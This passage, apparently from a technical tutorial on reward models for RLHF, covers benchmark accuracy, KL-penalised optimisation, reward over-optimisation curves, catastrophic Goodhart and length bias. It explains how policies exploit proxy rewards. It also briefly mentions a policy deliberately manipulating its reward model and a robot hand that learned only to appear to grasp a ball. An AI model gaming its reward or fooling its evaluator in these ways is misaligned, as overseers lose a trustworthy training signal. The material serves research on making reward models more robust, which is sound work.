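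If one language model provides the AI feedback for both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, accuracy on the held-out pairs measures how well the reward model imitates that language model. Also testing on a few hundred human-labelled pairs, and reporting that accuracy separately, would show whether the reward model has learned what people prefer.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to avoid reusing old prompts. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, and they checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-ranked model on their list.

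| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the right answer | Top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote over sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 |
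| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The overall score, 84.1, is the unweighted average of the six scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose language model on the list, scored 79.5 as a judge. Factuality still depends on AI labels. The team had GPT-4o sort the responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate from each set of four, then discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

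Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but some of the drop comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. A model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would pick it out of four 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent.

Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. If red scores 2.0, green 1.6 and brown 0.5, the model meets both criteria. If red scores 3.0 instead, the model fails the second, because the spread among right answers is 1.4 and the gap between green and brown is 1.1. Such scores would reward the policy more for switching from green to red than for switching from brown to green.

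### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will do in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The average quality of a reward model's choices had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The team deliberately used a weak generator because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the reward models had little to choose between. The 0.87 figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a strong policy.

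For reinforcement learning, RewardBench 2 is mainly useful for identifying bad reward models. Three of the 17 reward models in its PPO experiments had trained on data with reversed labels, and they scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them had final scores of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, compared with 54.1 before training. Among reward models that scored above about 50 on the benchmark, a higher score made almost no difference to the policy if the reward model came from the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Two reward models from the same lineage as the policy but trained on different prompts scored about 66. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, below the 60 or so reached by policies trained with lower-scoring reward models.

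Switching benchmarks would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models in these experiments, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with scores on RewardBench and 0.96 with those on RM-Bench, though the three bad models inflate those figures.

Several papers have found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it trains. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not necessarily lead to the best policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models on RewardBench, and proposed a larger test with preferences from a diverse group of people. The problem also affects generative reward models,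 which write their judgements as text. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two such models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative.

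Their theory suggests one reason why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. In a simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy was initially much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Trained on these true rewards, it stalled on the mediocre answer. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one, even though an accuracy test would have scored the second reward lower. Which reward model works best depends on what the policy already tends to write, which a fixed set of answer pairs can't capture.

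### Equal accuracy, different choices

Reward models can also agree on every test available before policy training and disagree afterwards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call this underspecification, meaning that the preference data do not determine how a reward model scores text unlike the data.

To measure it, they pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. On held-out Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so that test showed little difference between them.

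The researchers then had pairs of these models choose the best of several summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models made the same choice.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Each reward model also scored the summaries it selected too highly. With 64 summaries to select from, the average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the selected one. Reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the same summaries 2.35 on average, so about three quarters of the gain remained.

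The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Testing on held-out preference pairs could not have revealed this, because those pairs come from the same distribution as the training data and the policy had moved away from it.

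A developer can run a smaller version of this experiment by training a second reward model, built on a different base model, on the same labels and checking how often the two pick the same response from the policy's samples. The developer has to repeat the check as the policy trains, because its samples change. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the reward models are right, because models trained on the same labels can share a mistake. In the same experiments, all the reward models sometimes gave high scores to the same kinds of bad response.

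## Optimising a policy against the score, and how far it can go

Reward models give increasingly different scores to a policy's responses as the policy moves away from the text the models were trained on, so developers have to decide how far to let it move. They usually limit this movement with a KL penalty, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

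Averaged over the policy's responses to a prompt, the penalised reward is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses that the policy π writes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with what happens without the second term. The policy with the highest average score then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Asked for a joke, it would tell the same one every time. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself show that the reward is wrong.

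With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective shows why:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the divergence from π* is zero.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If the reference policy gives the long and short bread answers equally often, the long one ends up with 2.72/3.72 of the probability, which is the 73% given earlier. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

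Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. The arbitrary offsets of a Bradley–Terry model therefore don't change the best policy, although they can disturb PPO during training. The scale of the scores does matter, because the formula depends on r/β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If the long answer leads by two points at β = 1, the best policy gives it 88% of the time, and the same is true if it leads by one point at β = 0.5. Training a Bradley–Terry model for longer can widen the gaps between its scores, which weakens the penalty even if β stays the same. A value of β that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

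Setting a fixed limit on the KL divergence, in nats, avoids the problem. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also writes the task as maximising the average reward under such a limit. The best policy has the same exponential form, but the limit now determines the divisor of the scores, so doubling the scores doubles the divisor and leaves the policy unchanged.

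### How much reward a given divergence allows

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) moves the whole distribution up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in score = σ √(2 KL)

The first nat of divergence from the reference policy raises the average score by 1.41 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes four nats in total. Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more than this at the same divergence, as long as the tails of the reference policy's scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Because the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, researchers usually plot results against that square root, which Gao and colleagues call d.

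The formula also predicts that halving β will quadruple the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies against one reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the policies' final divergences from the reference policy were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, which is close for a theory that ignores how PPO reaches its result.

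*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence. Most studies use this formula and treat the result as exact. Suppose the reference policy only ever gives the two bread answers, equally often, and the long one scores higher. Best-of-8 picks the long one 255 times out of 256, which is a divergence of 0.67 nats, but the formula gives 1.20. In this example the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The error is small when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as is normal for long answers. For questions with one-word answers, the formula can overstate the divergence considerably.

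Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response scores higher than a fresh one from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 64, so the win rate against the reference policy becomes uninformative long before the optimisation stops.

### The founding experiment

To measure what happens to the true reward when a policy is optimised against a proxy, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human judges. Their proxies were GPT-3 models with a scalar head and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The starting policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations and generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher. They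 trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs. The answers to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show the effect of best-of-n against a proxy with 12 million parameters.

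| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples the proxy finds the right answer, and with thirty it has already found something it scores higher. A single question gives a ragged sequence like this one. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rises smoothly and then falls, and two simple curves fit it well:

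best-of-n: R(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d)

R is the average gold reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength, which is also written β.

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several rather than deriving them. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n curve than for the reinforcement learning curve. They settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, where its predictions were still accurate. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small drifts, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

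### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold reward there is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 then gives n just under 148.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
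| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Sixteen samples give 90% of the maximum gain, and 1,000 samples, which is past the peak, still give 95%. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With a proxy like this one, the compute needed for sampling would stop a developer long before over-optimisation did serious damage.

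For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is β × d. The position of this peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. With β = 0.25 it comes at d = 20, or about 400 nats. The gold reward is back where it started at e times the peak's d, which is 7.4 times its divergence, and nothing in reinforcement learning makes the later nats as expensive as the later samples are in best-of-n.

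Gao and colleagues also used the curve to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels during training, but they did not test the prediction. Suppose a developer divides the drift into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold reward would be higher by β_RL × d × log k.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimisation. With the policy and the 90,000 training pairs fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a modest fall in β moves the peak much further out.

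More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A Bradley–Terry model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons. Three more passes through the same comparisons barely helped, lowering it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss comes from size or from data.

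The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, both small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence that far more capable policies won't exploit more of a reward model's mistakes.

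Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the reference policy already writes, while each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Some of PPO's changes add to the divergence without affecting either reward. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same thing with human raters, who judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when the reward model scored them equally, although the PPO policies had drifted further from the reference policy. A limit of 10 nats is therefore generous for best-of-n and may be tight for PPO.

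When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of against the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

### The KL penalty as a safeguard

In the runs with a KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, where its gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at that divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It did raise the proxy reward at each divergence, as the formula for the best policy implies, since that policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. This widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so Gao and colleagues left the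 penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to PPO's settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the reference policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random, because people disagree about that often. With a single reward model, the penalty prevented over-optimisation only at a strength of 0.2, which also removed a significant part of the gain. With several reward models combined, a strength of 0.01 was enough.

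The penalty can prevent over-optimisation by keeping the policy close enough to the reference policy. But it limits improvements as well as exploits, and its right strength depends on where the true reward peaks, which the developer cannot see from the proxy reward.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, using the policy's own probabilities as an implicit score. According to the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, DPO degrades in a similar way at higher divergences, sometimes before the first pass through the data ends.

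### Why noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall

The simplest explanation of the gap between proxy and gold is random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart. For responses with a proxy score of c, the expected gold reward is

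E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, the ratio is 2/3. A response that scores 3 on the proxy then has an expected gold reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected gold reward of 4. The proxy overstates every gain by half, but the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score because the ratio is a positive constant. Noise of this kind can make a reward curve too optimistic, but it cannot produce the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

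They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy's responses outside the range of the training data, where the relationship between the proxy and gold rewards weakens or reverses. For example, length may have always accompanied quality in the training data but stop doing so in these responses. They think noise explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy at the start, and extremal errors explain the β term, which bends the curve down. This explanation fits the decrease in β as the proxies grew, if larger proxies are more reliable on unfamiliar text, but no experiment separated the two causes.

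They left out the possibility that a policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, because they considered their models too weak to do so. They expect that the fitted curves might no longer hold for a stronger policy that could.

### Errors with heavy tails

The variance formula assumes normal noise. Noise from a distribution that makes extreme errors more likely can do much more harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

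Their main theorem says that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction takes the responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to 1/t. The average score rises by at least about one point, since the policy now earns more than t points 1/t of the time. The cost is roughly

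KL ≈ (1/t) × log[ (1/t) / P(score > t) ]

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If the policy raises the probability of a score above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred, its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of a score above 10,000 to one in 10,000 gives the same gain in mean score, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, reaching the same two probabilities would require divergences of about 50 and 5,000 nats. A KL penalty or budget therefore prevents these shifts in the normal case but barely limits them in the heavy-tailed one.

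If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and not from real differences in quality, such a policy gets an enormous proxy reward although its responses are on average no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think this is likely in several set-ups, for example when a developer caps the divergence or, as some implementations do, adjusts β during training to hold the divergence at a target. The policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere to keep the divergence the same.

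Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

They then checked which case real reward models resemble. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points. These results are evidence against accidental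 heavy tails in these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell. The most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of the true value. A little dependence can be enough, as one of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows. In the example, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about any response with a true value above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre responses in between, its scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2, too high as often as too low. About one sample in a billion has a true value above 6, but about one in 800 is a mediocre response that an error lifts above 6. Nearly every response that scores above 6 is therefore mediocre, and the average true value of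 responses above the threshold never rises much above 1, however high the threshold is.

Nothing in that example has a heavy tail or an average bias, so inspecting the score distribution or checking that the errors average out would not reveal the problem. The problem depends on whether the reward model makes its largest errors on responses that are not very good, and a developer can only learn that by having people, or another trusted judge, look at the highest-scoring responses.

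### How much drift the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat law for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may diverge from the reference policy by at most K nats. Then no method can gain more than

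σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the one Mroueh derived. The limit from M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any other response. At best, a policy can pick the best of the roughly 2pM responses that are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The team also constructs a policy whose gain grows at the same rate, so the formula gives an achievable rate as well as an upper bound. Random label errors change the constants in the formula but not its form.

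To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen 3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy, paired them, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked its highest-scoring response out of n for each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

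For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) curve also fit well for the larger proxies, when simulated noise reversed a third of the verdicts, and when the team reweighted the responses by exp(r/β) instead of picking the best one. The square root is harder to confirm, because a curve in log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The difference between these two curves was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The safe conclusion is that the achievable gain grows very slowly with more comparisons.

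The law implies that the KL budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up improvement that the data could support, while a larger one lets the policy drift further than the data can guide it, so any further rise in the proxy reward is likely to be error. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on K from about 7 to 13 nats, and the possible gain by 37%.

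These figures are a guide to how a budget should change, not to how large it should be. Nobody knows p for a real dataset. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a trained reward model generalises from the responses it has seen. Real gold scores weren't quite normal either, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts the team examined. Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. PPO uses up divergence on changes that affect neither reward, so a budget that suits best-of-n would probably stop it too soon. The formula also flattens out once K passes the limit from the data and never turns down, so it describes where the gain should end but doesn't explain the fall that follows.

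### A gold model in place of people

Most of the curves above come from experiments in which a reward model replaces human judgement. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, tested that substitution directly. It compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on labels from language models, all from the same 7-billion-parameter starting policy. Humans judged the policies trained on human labels, and language models judged the others.

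With human labels, better optimisation against the reward model raised the win rate at first and then lowered it. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell. This difference could not be predicted from GPT-4's accuracy, because its choices matched the majority of three human annotators about as often as another annotator's did (65% against 66%). Using GPT-4 also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, but with people as labellers and judges, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons against an OpenAI model and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%.

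*AlpacaFarm* attributes the absence of a fall to the consistency of GPT-4's labels. Single human annotations differed from the majority of three 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4's, and noisier labels make a worse reward model. Over-optimisation appeared when the researchers switched to 13 different simulated annotators and reversed 25% of the verdicts at random, and the random reversals alone seemed to be enough to produce it. Gao and colleagues did see a fall, even though their gold model never contradicted itself, so noise can't be the only cause. Their proxies were much smaller than their gold model, which may have had the same effect as noise.

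In AI feedback, a developer who uses one language model both to label the training pairs and to judge the trained policy has the same setup as the GPT-4 version of the experiment. A flat or rising curve from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the policy hasn't passed its peak.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own design, which leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Labellers can reward a response that only looks right, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. They also note that reward models tend to resemble each other. Their gold model and proxies were all built on GPT-3, so any mistake that came from GPT-3 would have raised both scores and would not have shown up in the gap between them.

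For the question about the sponge, the proxy at n = 30,000 picked an answer about potholes, in which the water damages passing cars. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so by the gold reward the extra sampling had improved the answer.

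## Length: what reward models prefer and what policies learn

Even a slight preference for length in a reward model can make a policy much more long-winded. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and the score rises by 0.002 for each extra token. Fifty extra tokens are then worth only a tenth of a point. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which at β = 0.1 is exp(0.02 × length). If lengths are normally distributed, this leaves their spread unchanged and moves their mean:

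shift = (score per token / β) × (standard deviation of length)² = 0.02 × 2,500 = 50 tokens

The average answer grows from 200 to 250 tokens. The increase depends on the variance in answer length, so if lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the average would rise by 200 tokens instead of 50.

An accuracy test would probably miss a preference this small. If ordinary scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, length has a correlation of only 0.17 with the score and accounts for about 3% of its variation. The shift can also be written in terms of that correlation, ρ, and the policy's total divergence from the reference policy:

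shift = ρ × (standard deviation of length) × √(2 KL)

In the example the total divergence is 18 nats, so the shift is 0.17 × 50 × 6, which is 50 tokens again.

The calculation assumes that lengths follow a normal distribution, the score rises linearly with length, nothing else in the score varies with length, and training reaches the best policy. Real lengths often have a long right tail, which makes the shift larger, and in extreme cases only the cap on answer length limits it. The shift is smaller if the score levels off for long answers.

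The second formula also holds if the reward model measures quality perfectly and longer answers happen to be better, so growth in length doesn't prove that the reward model is faulty.

### How much of the reward gain was length

By 2023 several teams had noticed that RLHF lengthens answers, but most had dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They used three preference datasets:

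- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with the preference taken from users' upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs made with Yang and colleagues' contrasting requests, here for a helpful and an unhelpful answer.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that PPO made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy longer on three datasets, each with its own reward model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

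"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) separates the effect of length from other changes by sorting the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average scores within each band. Suppose short answers score 1.0 before training and 1.1 after it, while long answers go from 2.0 to 2.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the policy's average score rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, comes from higher scores at the same length.

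By this measure, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because training made the answers so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave shares of 15%, 19% and 57%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

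The stronger penalty also roughly tests the drift formula, which predicts that tripling β cuts the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger drop than predicted. It hardly changed on Stack (54 tokens to 47) or RLCD (35 to 38). The length limit can explain the Stack result but not the RLCD one. The formula therefore helps explain why small preferences matter, but it can't forecast a particular run.

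### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

r(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, and they set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They kept the KL penalty. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The judges were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are language models, and the percentages are how often these judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

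| Dataset | Starting model | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 141 tokens, 48% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 249 tokens, 57% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 117 tokens, 52% |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the formula and the learned reward models are indistinguishable by this test. On WebGPT, the reward model led to answers that were 112 tokens longer but not measurably better.

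The judges may themselves prefer long answers, as the researchers acknowledge, but they did not choose on length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but did worse. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy wrote still longer answers on both datasets (167 and 163 tokens), and its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of adding tokens, such as repetition, so the policy adds description instead. If so, part of what looked like learning from preferences was a general effect of training a model to write somewhat more while staying close to its usual style.

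### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

Reward models favour length much more than their training datasets do. The longer answer is labelled as better in 56% of WebGPT's pairs, 60% of Stack's and 63% of RLCD's. But when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, the reward models' scores had a correlation with length of 0.55 to 0.72 within a prompt.

They traced the gap to what the reward model learns easily. They recorded how confidently the model ranked each training pair over successive passes through the data. For most pairs, the model kept giving the two answers almost equal scores, so it learned little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer had overwhelmingly won in those it ranked confidently and wrongly. A minority of easy pairs in which the longer answer won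 seems to have shaped much of the model.

One remedy is to balance the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. The researchers did this by discarding pairs.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after balancing (%) | Score–length correlation | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5 | 52.6 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
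| Stack | 70.0 | 61.9 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0 | 73.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. The balanced model for Stack still ranked answers well above chance. The policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens versus 203), and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time.

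On RLCD, the correlation between length and score remained after balancing. The better answer in each pair came from a request for helpfulness, so it probably differs from the worse one in several ways, such as being more detailed or more willing to engage. Balancing makes the two answers equally long on average but leaves those other differences. A model that learns to reward detail will still score longer answers higher, because they tend to be more detailed. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with accuracy staying at 73%.

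### Newer reward models can penalise length

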